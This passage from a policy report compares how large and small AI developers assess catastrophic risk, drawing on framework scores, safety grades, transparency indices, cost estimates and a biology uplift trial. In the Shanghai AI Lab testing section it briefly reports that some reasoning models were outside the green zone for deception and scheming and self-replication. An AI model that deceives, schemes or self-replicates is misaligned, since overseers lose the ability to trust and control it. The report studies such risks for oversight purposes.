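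If a model approaches a threshold, G42 promises to add safeguards, change how the model behaves or limit its release. It also promises internal audits, yearly outside reviews and a public report on what it has learned.

G42 planned to spend the first six months setting up the board and basic security and defining the dangerous capabilities. The next six months were for monitoring and attack exercises, with continuous improvement after that. On that schedule, the company should have had the main parts in place by February 2026. The reports and outside reviews would be the best evidence that it did.

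### Naver's change of direction

Naver was early. It published its first framework on 17 June 2024, less than a month after the Seoul summit.

In that first version, NAVER (2024) named two risks, loss of control and misuse, that would fit easily into a leading laboratory's framework. It defined loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", and its main example of misuse was biochemical weapons.

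To assess the risk of loss of control, Naver planned to evaluate its frontier systems every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. It suggested using training compute as a rough indicator of capability. Naver set no evaluation cycle for systems below the frontier, and it would decide later how to handle systems more advanced than any that existed.

For misuse, staff would ask whether a system was for general or special purposes, and how much it needed safety guardrails:

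- General purpose, low need: release the system and monitor it.
- General purpose, high need: hold it back until further safety measures are in place.
- Special purpose, low need: give access only to authorised users.
- Special purpose, high need: do not release it.

The last rule is stricter than many companies' promises, but its effect depended heavily on how staff applied it. Naver published no test for loss of control and no score separating a low need for guardrails from a high one, so two careful employees could classify the same model differently.

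Two years later, Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) replaced this approach with one built around the company's services. It no longer names loss of control or weapons, and it drops the quarterly evaluations and the sixfold trigger. Naver now aims to protect users, other members of society and the "AI service ecosystem" from three kinds of harm: danger to life and physical safety, economic damage and unjust discrimination.

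How much Naver checks a service depends mainly on where people will use it. The company first asks whether the service belongs to a "special domain", meaning an area that South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, treats as high-impact. A special-domain service that could seriously affect people gets an impact assessment before launch and continuing safety evaluations afterwards. A service that is narrow in scope and unlikely to have much impact gets safety measures suited to its use, and Naver handles further problems after launch.

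Naver made the change because a single model no longer handles every request. Its products, which include a shopping agent, increasingly combine large and small models, some its own and some from other companies. The same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another, and a review of the model alone would miss the difference. Naver has also set up an AI Safety Center to work with the teams that run each service, while the board keeps the final say on safety.

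Naver's new framework is a good way for a firm with tens of millions of users to find everyday harms. A shopping agent that wastes people's money is a more immediate problem for Naver than human disempowerment. But the framework gives staff no particular reason to check whether a model could help with a weapon. Although the category "Protecting life and physical safety" is broad enough to include that risk, and Naver says it based the new categories on the misuse risks in the first version, outsiders can no longer tell whether anyone checks for it.

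Naver's and Cohere's frameworks both start from the customer and focus on harms that people already experience, and neither sets a threshold for catastrophic risk. Of the four smaller developers with a framework, only Magic and G42 have published capability thresholds.

### Developers without a framework

The Future of Life Institute grades companies' testing separately from their frameworks. Its risk assessment category covers what companies have done with their current flagship models. The reviewers look for dangerous-capability evaluations and a serious effort to draw out the model's full ability. They also look for uplift trials, independent review of the company's tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws.

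Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F in this category. The grade mostly covers the third step of an assessment, testing the model, and how far outsiders can check the results.

Some of the four firms graded F still do safety work. The institute credits Z.ai with some safety research built into its products, arrangements for responding to incidents, and some protection against risks from using models inside the company. It finds Alibaba more open than its peers about its models' tendency to be misaligned, or to behave in ways the developer didn't intend. Alibaba also has two groups working on safety, one in the team that builds its Qwen models and one in the wider company's security department.

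The institute judges Mistral and DeepSeek less favorably and lists no progress for either. It accuses Mistral's leaders of playing down the risks of frontier AI and at times dismissing them.

The reviewers think that even the credit they gave the Chinese companies largely reflects China's regulations rather than the firms' own initiative. They call leaving the most extreme risks entirely to the government "complete passivity". This is a little harsh, since a company that follows a demanding law may do more than one that writes an ambitious policy and ignores it. But a firm that waits for instructions probably won't look for dangers its regulator hasn't thought of.

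The grades also partly reflect which companies answered the institute's survey. Reviewers relied on public documents and the survey, which only Z.ai returned among these four. Any work that Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba did privately would not have counted toward their grades.

### What smaller developers do instead

Smaller developers rarely carry out all seven steps of a catastrophic risk assessment. Instead, they use several cheaper substitutes. These can be reasonable for a weak model, but each leaves different things unchecked.

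Smaller developers most often use content-safety benchmarks, which measure whether a model produces hateful, biased or otherwise harmful text. Cohere has used BOLD, for example. Naver built its own sets of test questions, SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ, to check its HyperCLOVA X models for problems specific to Korean language and society. In April 2024, it also held a public event where participants tried to provoke harmful output in seven areas, including cyberattacks, disinformation and discrimination.

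Tests like these are useful, since an English-language benchmark from a leading laboratory might well miss a Korean slur. But they mostly measure what a model will say rather than what it can do. A model that refuses every question about pathogens would score well on content safety. If someone later removed the refusals, which is easier when the weights are public, the score would not show how much help the model could give.

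A firm that builds a product on another company's model, such as one from Anthropic or OpenAI, can also reasonably rely on that developer's system card instead of repeating months of work, as long as it doesn't change the model or its safeguards. Further training can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and connecting it to new tools can give it abilities that the original testers never examined. This approach also fails when the original developer has published little. A start-up that adapts a DeepSeek model has no framework to consult, and the risk may go unassessed at both companies.

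Responsibility can also shift towards the customer. Cohere lets businesses run its models on their own computers, where it has no access to their data. It monitors for abuse when it can see how people use a model, and when it can't, it works with customers to make sure they understand that they are responsible for monitoring. Banks and government departments may be quite good at this, but if one customer noticed a worrying pattern, Cohere might never hear of it and so could not warn the others.

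Magic's policy is an example of deferral, in which a firm runs only basic checks until its models reach a certain level. METR's example framework for "pre-frontier" developers follows the same principle. Under it, a firm runs low-cost evaluations while its models are substantially behind both the leading models and any known to be hazardous. Once a model passes a threshold for general capability, the firm must test more thoroughly and adopt safeguards that match the dangers it finds.

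The second comparison matters because a developer that measured itself only against the leaders could stay "behind" forever as they progressed, even after its own models had become dangerous. METR's wording avoids this by including hazardous models of any rank. Deferral still works only if someone checks whether a model has passed the trigger and the firm can then find testers quickly, which is hard for a team of thirty engineers that needs a panel of virologists.

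### Tests by outsiders after release

Some firms rely on outsiders for the hardest tests. Cohere submits its public models for outside benchmarks and attack exercises. SecureBio regularly runs biology checks on models from ten developers, whether or not those developers run such checks themselves. Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, which makes it easier to study than a closed one.

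*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) reports one of the broadest tests of this kind. The lab tested recent models from several developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. It set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for risks that no developer should accept. Models below the yellow line were in the green zone, which meant they were suitable for ordinary release with monitoring.

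No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most stayed in the green zone for self-replication and deception, though some reasoning models did not. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were effective at influencing people.

The biology result was the least certain. The researchers could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and said they would need more detailed work to conclude more. An outside laboratory had found a possible early warning of the kind of risk that Cohere had set aside a few months before for lack of evidence. The finding gives the models' developers good reason to look more closely, though it doesn't prove that the models would help an attacker.

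The study dates from July 2025, and the companies whose models it tested have since released much more capable ones. Its results shouldn't reassure anyone about those newer models.

Outside tests also come late. If an outsider finds a problem in an open-weight model after release, the developer can fix the next version, but people will already have copies of the old one. Anthropic, by contrast, can delay a launch or add a safeguard when UK government testers find a problem in an unreleased model. Outsiders choose which models to test, so they may never test one from an obscure firm.

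## How wide is the measured gap on catastrophic risk?

Three teams have scored AI developers side by side, and their results differ on how much size matters. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the promises in twelve frontier safety frameworks. The start-ups Cohere and Magic averaged less than half the score of the other ten companies. The Future of Life Institute graded the safety practices of nine leading developers. Mistral and DeepSeek, which have relatively small revenues and staffs, came last, but xAI scored only slightly higher despite having far more money. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored thirteen developers on how much they disclose in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and start-ups did about as well as established firms.

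### What twelve companies promise

Stelling and colleagues checked each framework against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four areas with equal weight:

- Risk identification covers whether the company names known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and whether it has turned that into measurable thresholds.
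- Risk treatment covers the safeguards it promises and how it will check that they work.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and what outsiders get to know.

A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% if it made an exemplary commitment, with fixed steps in between. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

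One criterion is whether the company has described the most harm it would accept, for example as a number of deaths for biological risks or a sum of money for cyberattacks. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
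| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

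The top and bottom overall scores are 26 percentage points apart, but all the scores are low. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a demanding standard, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean it does a third of what it should.

Some smaller firms match or outscore larger ones in individual categories. Cohere scored more than twice as high as xAI for risk treatment, and Magic scored slightly higher than Microsoft and Nvidia for risk analysis. Microsoft tied with Cohere and Naver for the lowest score in risk identification.

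Two of the scores need particular caution. SaferAI helped write G42's framework and then placed it third, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. Even under strict marking, a framework has an advantage if people who know the marking scheme helped write it. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Cohere's last place partly reflects its approach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia are the three missing from that list. SaferAI's criteria reward such thresholds, so a company that rejects them loses marks on several criteria. But this can't be the full explanation, because Nvidia, like Cohere, focuses on risks in particular areas of use, and it scored twice as high.

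### A worked comparison by size

If only the start-ups Cohere and Magic count as small, the small developers' scores of 8% and 11% average 9.5%. The other ten scores average 21% (210 ÷ 10).

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leaders, account for only part of that gap. Without them, the other eight larger companies average about 18%, and the gap shrinks from 11.5 points to 8.4. Excluding G42 because of SaferAI's involvement hardly changes the result, since the other nine larger companies would still average 20.7%.

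If size had nothing to do with the scores, two companies picked at random would both land in the bottom three about once in 22 tries, so luck alone is a fairly unlikely explanation. But the average for small firms is based on only two companies, so one more could change it a lot. If another start-up had published a framework as good as G42's, the average would have risen to 14.3%, and the gap would have shrunk by more than two-fifths.

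Cohere and Magic scored badly for different reasons. Cohere rejected tests for catastrophic risk, while Magic only postponed them. Being small doesn't by itself explain either decision, and two cases are too few to tell which is typical of other start-ups.

The result also depends heavily on the definition of "small":

| Companies counted as small | Their average | Average of the rest |
|---|---|---|
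| Cohere and Magic | 9.5% | 21.0% |
| Cohere, Magic and Naver | 9.7% | 22.2% |
| Those that train with far less compute (Cohere, Magic, Naver, G42) | 13.3% | 22.0% |
| All start-ups, including Anthropic and OpenAI | 21.5% | 17.9% |

Wan and colleagues classed both Anthropic and OpenAI as start-ups in 2025, so the last row may look odd now that Anthropic has revenue in the billions. Under that definition, the small companies do better than the large ones.

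Naver is the most informative case in the table because it is a large company by revenue and domestic users, yet it scored 10%, between the two start-ups. Having money and staff wasn't enough to produce a detailed framework. Having weaker models doesn't clearly explain the low scores better than company size does. Naver's and Cohere's models both trail the leading ones, but G42 also trains with far less compute than the leaders, and it scored more than twice as high as Naver. Naver's score is for its first framework, which it has since replaced.

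### Grades for nine leading developers

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers far more than frameworks. Its 37 indicators cover six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

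The risk assessment grade is the most relevant to catastrophic risk because it covers tests rather than promises. The earlier overall scores in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition.

| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Risk assessment, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 (C or C+) | C+ |
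| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | C+ |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | F |

The institute gives OpenAI a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the discussion of results, though the numerical score is the same in both.

Three companies share the top grade for risk assessment, and the rest are well behind. The reviewers thought OpenAI's tests covered the widest range of risks, and they praised Anthropic's tests of scheming and automated AI research. They found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, including a lack of data on whether its model could do AI research.

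The leaders' risk assessments also had gaps. None of the nine companies had run an uplift trial on the flagship model the institute examined, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. A smaller developer that matched the leaders' practices would therefore earn only a C+ for risk assessment.

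These scores don't follow company size very closely. Meta, one of the world's largest companies, has half of Anthropic's score, and Alibaba Cloud, part of another very large company, scores the same as the much smaller Z.ai. Mistral and DeepSeek are small by revenue and headcount and come last, which fits the idea that small firms do less. But xAI has more resources than either and scores only slightly higher overall.

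The index can't show much about ordinary small developers, such as a start-up with thirty engineers and a mediocre model, because the institute mainly chooses companies with very capable models. It also includes at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

The gap between the leaders and the others grew slightly between the two editions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind averaged 2.35 in the winter and 2.32 in the summer, while the average for the other five companies graded both times fell from 1.08 to 0.84. Most of that fall came from DeepSeek and xAI. Some of it may be due to changes in the evidence, since for the first time xAI did not return the institute's survey, and the institute added two indicators on current harms. Meta, which had a new and more detailed framework, scored higher.

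### Does disclosure follow size?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies tell the public. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. About a third concern the data, computing power and other resources that went into a model, and the rest cover the model itself, including its risks, and what happens after release. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record. The average score was 41.

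In a comparison of six companies, the ranking matches company size poorly. The risk column gives the share of points each company earned on five indicators, which cover the risks it considered, its tests for them and the outsiders who helped.

| Company | Total out of 100 | Risks | Type of company | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | Established | Businesses |
| Writer | 72 | 40% | Start-up | Businesses |
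| AI21 Labs | 66 | 60% | Start-up | Businesses |
| OpenAI | 35 | 60% | Start-up | Businesses and consumers |
| Meta | 31 | 20% | Established | Consumers |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | Established | Businesses and consumers |

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs average 78, and the other three average 27. Writer builds language models for companies, and AI21 Labs is an Israeli developer of open-weight models. Both have far less money than OpenAI or Meta but disclosed about twice as much. On the risk indicators alone, AI21 Labs scored the same as OpenAI and well above Meta.

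Wan and colleagues also compared all six established firms with all seven start-ups. They report averages of 46.4 and 35.6, which would suggest a modest advantage for the established firms, but these figures don't match the groups they list. Averaging the final scores gives practically the same result for both groups, 41.0 for the established firms and 40.4 for the start-ups. The established firms average 46.4 only if xAI is left out. Leaving out IBM instead lowers their average to 30.2, well below the start-ups. A result that changes this much when one company is removed can't support a general claim about size in either direction.

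The type of customer is a better predictor. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask more questions because a company that builds on a model takes on some of its risks.

Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into reporting. Seven companies, including all of the top three, prepared their own reports for the index and averaged 54. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, which averaged 25. AI21 Labs gained 19 points by responding to its first set of scores. Companies that already disclose a lot may be more willing to take part, so writing a report probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Meta and OpenAI also wrote reports, and neither scored well.

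Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), a summary of the results, attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency. It points out that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Neither company shrank in that time, which seems to support the explanation. But the two falls are weak evidence that either company became more secretive, because more than half of the indicators were new in 2025 and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Mistral had also written its own report in 2024 but left this to the researchers in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

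The transparency index gives only limited evidence about catastrophic risk. A company can earn most of its points by describing its data, computing power and usage rules, and the risk indicators also count ordinary problems such as unreliable or biased answers. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs top the index, but none is among the twelve companies whose frameworks SaferAI scored. The results show that a start-up can document its work thoroughly, but not whether it has tested its models for help with weapons or loss of control.

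### Other differences between the companies

Companies of different sizes also differ in other ways that could affect their scores.

**Country** is the hardest factor to separate from size. In the SaferAI study, the nine American companies (counting Google DeepMind with its parent) average 21%, while G42, Naver and Cohere average 14%. Those three are also among the four firms with far less training compute, and they are based outside the United States, where most of the leading laboratories and much of the debate about catastrophic risk are. The fourth firm, Magic, is American but did not score high.

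The same problem affects the Future of Life Institute's grades, where all four companies from outside the United States score below 0.9. Comparing companies from the same country helps a little. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, both Chinese, differ greatly in size but have almost the same score, which suggests that national conditions matter. To make the comparison fairer, the institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese law, and Wan and colleagues had a Chinese speaker search for documents that an English search might have missed.

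Some of the gap could come from smaller firms having less advanced models rather than from neglect. A weaker model has fewer dangerous abilities to find, but SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute apply the same standards to every developer. Cohere would lose marks for not setting thresholds even if its models were too weak to cross any. This explanation doesn't apply to xAI, whose model Wan and colleagues place at the technical frontier.

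The effect of **open weights** depends on what is being measured. The five developers in the transparency index with open-weight flagship models average 50, compared with 35 for the other eight. But IBM and AI21 Labs produce that advantage, and the other three (DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) average only 30. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud also have low grades from the Future of Life Institute. One of its indicators in the area of current harms asks whether a company stops users from training the safeguards out of a model, which a developer can't easily do once anyone can download the weights.

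Anthropic and OpenAI are much younger than Microsoft and Amazon, but their frameworks scored almost twice as high, even though older companies have had more time to hire lawyers and write policies. The age of the policy may matter more than the age of the company, because a firm that has revised its framework several times has had more chances to deal with criticism. Anthropic's framework was already at version 2.2 when SaferAI scored it, while Naver's was a first attempt.

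Each comparison includes only nine to thirteen companies, too few to separate these influences reliably with statistics. Researchers would need several companies that differ in size but are alike in country, model quality and release policy, and hardly any such groups exist.

### Companies without a score

SaferAI could score only companies that had published a framework. That probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, because the small firms most interested in catastrophic risk are the most likely to publish.

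Mistral, Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI and Inflection AI had promised frameworks but not published them. By a rough calculation, counting all five as small firms with a score of 0% lowers the average for small firms from 9.5% to 2.7%. Adding Alibaba as a large firm with 0% lowers the average for firms not counted as small only from 21% to about 19%.

Those zeros would be fair scores for the companies' public promises, but not fair estimates of what the companies do. The calculation also leaves out hundreds of developers too obscure to have been asked for a framework, and nobody knows how many of them run any tests.

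The Future of Life Institute also grades companies without frameworks, and it gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- in this area instead of an F. Reviewers credited both with having dedicated safety teams. The institute says companies without a framework otherwise earned marks only for signing general safety commitments, so these grades are weak evidence of how a company would respond to a dangerous model.

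The transparency index is missing some large companies as well. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers, and 10 received no score. Cohere, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple declined to take part, and Zhipu, now Z.ai, didn't reply. One company said its staff were too busy to write a report, a reason that would be believable from a small firm. Another said this kind of transparency didn't suit companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest-scoring companies all sell to businesses.

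### Promises and conduct

SaferAI's percentages describe what companies have committed to in writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it promises. They also scored whether a framework included a process, not how good the process was, so a company could earn marks for a capability threshold set far too high.

xAI shows how far promises and conduct can diverge. In its framework it committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card. An earlier draft had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final version no longer included them. xAI still scored 21% for risk analysis, the same as Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who could look at what xAI had done, called its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

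Whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher depends on the method. Meta is one point ahead in SaferAI's study because it describes threats in more detail and makes firmer commitments to monitor its models after release. But the Future of Life Institute gave Meta a D+ for risk assessment and Google DeepMind a C+. AI Lab Watch, an independent project that also looks beyond frameworks, scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. The institute's risk assessment grades are a better guide than SaferAI's percentages to whether a model has been seriously tested.

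Those grades don't cover the smaller developers that have published frameworks. Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42 appear only in SaferAI's study, so the three comparisons include scores for their promises but not for the tests they have run.

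## How much of the difference comes from money and staff?

Cost only partly explains why some small developers publish no tests for catastrophic risk, though it is the usual explanation. Some tests need specialists and laboratories that few start-ups could pay for. But several steps of an assessment are cheap, and some rich companies skip those too.

### The fixed-cost argument

Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon takes about the same work whether ten thousand people will use the model or a hundred million, so a developer with less revenue must spend a larger share of it on the test. If a developer releases n models a year and each costs F to assess, assessment takes up nF/R of its yearly revenue R.

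All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Developer | Models a year (n) | Cost per model (F) | Revenue (R) | Burden (nF/R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2 | $2 million | $20 million | 20% |
| Giant | 4 | $2 million | $20 billion | 0.04% |
| Giant with more expensive tests | 4 | $20 million | $20 billion | 0.4% |

The start-up's burden is 500 times the giant's, even though the giant assesses twice as many models. If the giant spends ten times as much on each model, its burden is still a fiftieth of the start-up's. If each firm instead set aside 1% of its revenue, the start-up would have $100,000 to spend on each model and the giant would have $50 million.

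The formula leaves out some annual costs that don't depend on the number of releases, such as a security team to guard unreleased models. If these come to S, the burden is (S + nF)/R. With S at $1 million, the start-up's burden would rise from 20% to 25%, while the giant's would barely change. A firm that releases several similar models can also reuse its results, as Anthropic did when it compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, whereas a start-up with one release a year has no recent assessment to compare with.

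Other costs grow with use, which helps small firms. A developer with few users has fewer conversations to screen and fewer incidents to investigate.

Outsiders sometimes pay for part of a developer's risk assessment. For example, METR tested Opus 5.5 without charging Anthropic. But much of this free testing may go to the leading developers, which can most easily afford to pay for it.

### Adding published figures

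At a hypothetical $2 million each, four assessments a year would have cost 2.1% of Anthropic's reported revenue in 2024 and 0.17% in 2025. The revenue figures come from its share prospectus. A company selling shares benefits from showing fast growth, but it faces legal penalties for false figures.

Revenue can understate how much a start-up has to spend, because many start-ups are funded by investors. Two assessments a year at $2 million each would use 0.8% of the $500 million that Cohere raised, and at $10 million each they would use 4%. The money has to cover everything else Cohere does, possibly for several years, but a company with that much funding could afford more than a few bias benchmarks.

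Staff time can be harder to find than money. Suppose a team of three spends 20 business days on each of the European Code's four named risks, which is the time the Code's drafters recommend for most evaluations. The work would take 240 person-days, slightly more than one person works in a year. That is about 7% of a year's staff time at a 15-person start-up and 0.02% at a company with 5,000 employees.

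The drafters' figure is a recommended minimum, so it doesn't show how long companies actually spend. The drafters also wanted thorough tests and would not have to pay for them. Few firms with 15 employees train models powerful enough to fall under the Code, so a firm that size is an extreme case.

### What the most expensive evidence requires

Whichever of these figures is used, some evidence would be beyond a start-up's means. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift study in a physical biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers kept the tasks separate and used a harmless virus, so nobody made anything dangerous.

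An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants the laboratory techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

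The trial mainly measured how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

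The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish the central tasks, but there were so few successes that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a rough calculation, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part.

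Even the smaller trial took about 22,600 hours of participants' time, roughly eleven years of full-time work for one person. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each and were paid by the hour. At a hypothetical wage of $20, their pay would total about $450,000, more than four times what the start-up in the example could spend on a whole model. The researchers also needed a secure laboratory, DNA sequencing, approval from an ethics board, and staff to carry samples without revealing who had made them.

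Grants from the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and would benefit from a finding that their models give little help. Staff from six large AI companies helped design or run the trial. The researchers registered their main question and planned analysis in advance, and the funders had no authority over the design. But the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication.

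Outside grants supported a trial that gave three leading developers evidence about their own models. The researchers chose those models because they did well on biology benchmarks, so a firm with weaker models would not have qualified.

A developer also can't easily repeat a trial like this for every release. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 before the trial's eight weeks were over, and Hong and colleagues published their results about six months later. None of the nine developers the Future of Life Institute graded in 2026 had run an uplift trial on the model the institute examined, so the cost of such trials explains little of the present gap between large and small developers.

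The trial shows what a firm can miss when it can afford only cheap tests. Language models had outscored experts on written biology benchmarks, but novices who used them were no more likely to finish the laboratory work than novices who didn't. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A start-up that runs only a written benchmark could therefore get an alarming score without knowing whether its model would help anyone in a laboratory. A firm could also underestimate the risk by relying on the trial's findings, since newer models may help much more than those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

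### What start-ups told interviewers

Interviews can help show whether firms lack the money for this work or choose to spend it on other things. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI products. "Responsible AI" includes fairness, privacy, transparency and safety, and the studies most often looked at fairness tests, explanations of what models do, and documentation.

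Deng and colleagues conclude that start-ups find it harder than large technology companies to get organisational support for this work. Large companies can have teams dedicated to it, while a start-up struggling to survive has little time for it. A 2021 study they cite, by Crockett and colleagues, found that people in small businesses and start-ups understood why they should check their models for bias, but their firms' pace and financial pressures gave them little opportunity to do so.

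Large companies also have trouble staffing this work. Many of the 161 studies in the review describe responsible AI teams as badly understaffed, and more than 120 mention that companies often give the work a lower priority than other AI development. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the failings of large firms.

The evidence on start-ups is much more limited. Deng and colleagues cite six studies for their comparison with large companies, all published between 2020 and 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For one of these, *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021), Hopkins and Booth interviewed 17 people, mostly from start-ups and other organisations outside the big technology companies, about how they launched projects, evaluated their models, thought about bias and dealt with privacy law.

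The interviewees worked on products in areas such as property services, pet care, fitness and language learning. Hopkins and Booth don't describe any of the interviewees' organisations as training general-purpose models, and some used little more than linear regression, a basic statistical method. Their answers are useful evidence about working with little money, but nobody asked them about weapons or loss of control.

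Lack of money limited the companies' tests. Training the same model several times on the same data can produce versions with different faults, so some companies train several and release the best. Only the most technically advanced company in the study did this. A pet-care start-up with fewer than 15 employees told the interviewers that it couldn't afford to.

Small firms also found cheaper ways to reduce risk. Two language-learning start-ups knew that users expected translations as good as Google's, but they could neither match that quality nor afford to buy it. They therefore limited what their products did, even though this may have driven some users away. A small developer of general-purpose models could similarly leave out a risky function it cannot test, although this is harder when the model itself can do many things.

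Interviewees at other kinds of company put more weight on priorities. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*. Eight worked at companies with more than 50,000 employees, and four at companies with 10 to 100. The researchers concluded that companies rarely oppose responsible AI but often neglect it when they have competing goals. All 16 interviewees mentioned fear of bad publicity as a major reason for companies to act.

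This is good evidence that a large budget doesn't guarantee careful work. It is weaker evidence about what a small firm could afford, because the researchers set out to learn what had persuaded companies to act, so they were likely to hear about persuasion. Two of the three authors worked at Arthur, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems and would gain if businesses gave this work higher priority.

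A much larger survey can't settle the question either. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) surveyed executives at 1,000 organisations but excluded companies with less than $499 million in annual revenue, which would have ruled out nearly every start-up. Several of its authors work at Accenture, a consultancy that advises companies on AI.

### Companies that don't fit the explanation

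Rich companies do not always complete even the cheap steps, which suggests that money is not the main obstacle. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, and Alibaba Cloud had no published framework by June 2026. Writing either document would cost companies of this size a negligible share of revenue.

The formula nF/R measures only a developer's ability to pay. Its willingness to pay depends on what it expects in return. If a stranger uses a model in an attack, most of the harm falls on people who are neither the developer's customers nor its shareholders. A rich company may therefore see little commercial benefit in looking for this risk unless customers, journalists or regulators are likely to ask about it.

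Anthropic's recent history also suggests that extra money has a limited effect. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about three and a half times its revenue in all of 2025, yet its overall grade from the Future of Life Institute was almost the same in the summer of 2026 as in the previous winter. Anthropic may have improved more than the grade shows, because more capable models are harder to assess and the institute had changed some of its indicators.

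Some companies with modest means do more than would be expected from the fixed-cost argument. Writer and AI21 Labs, for example, outscored OpenAI and Meta in the 2025 transparency index, and Magic, another start-up, has a policy with a clear trigger for further tests. Competition may be a reason, besides demand from business customers. Interviews by Wang and colleagues suggest that a company unable to compete on computing power can use responsible AI to stand out.

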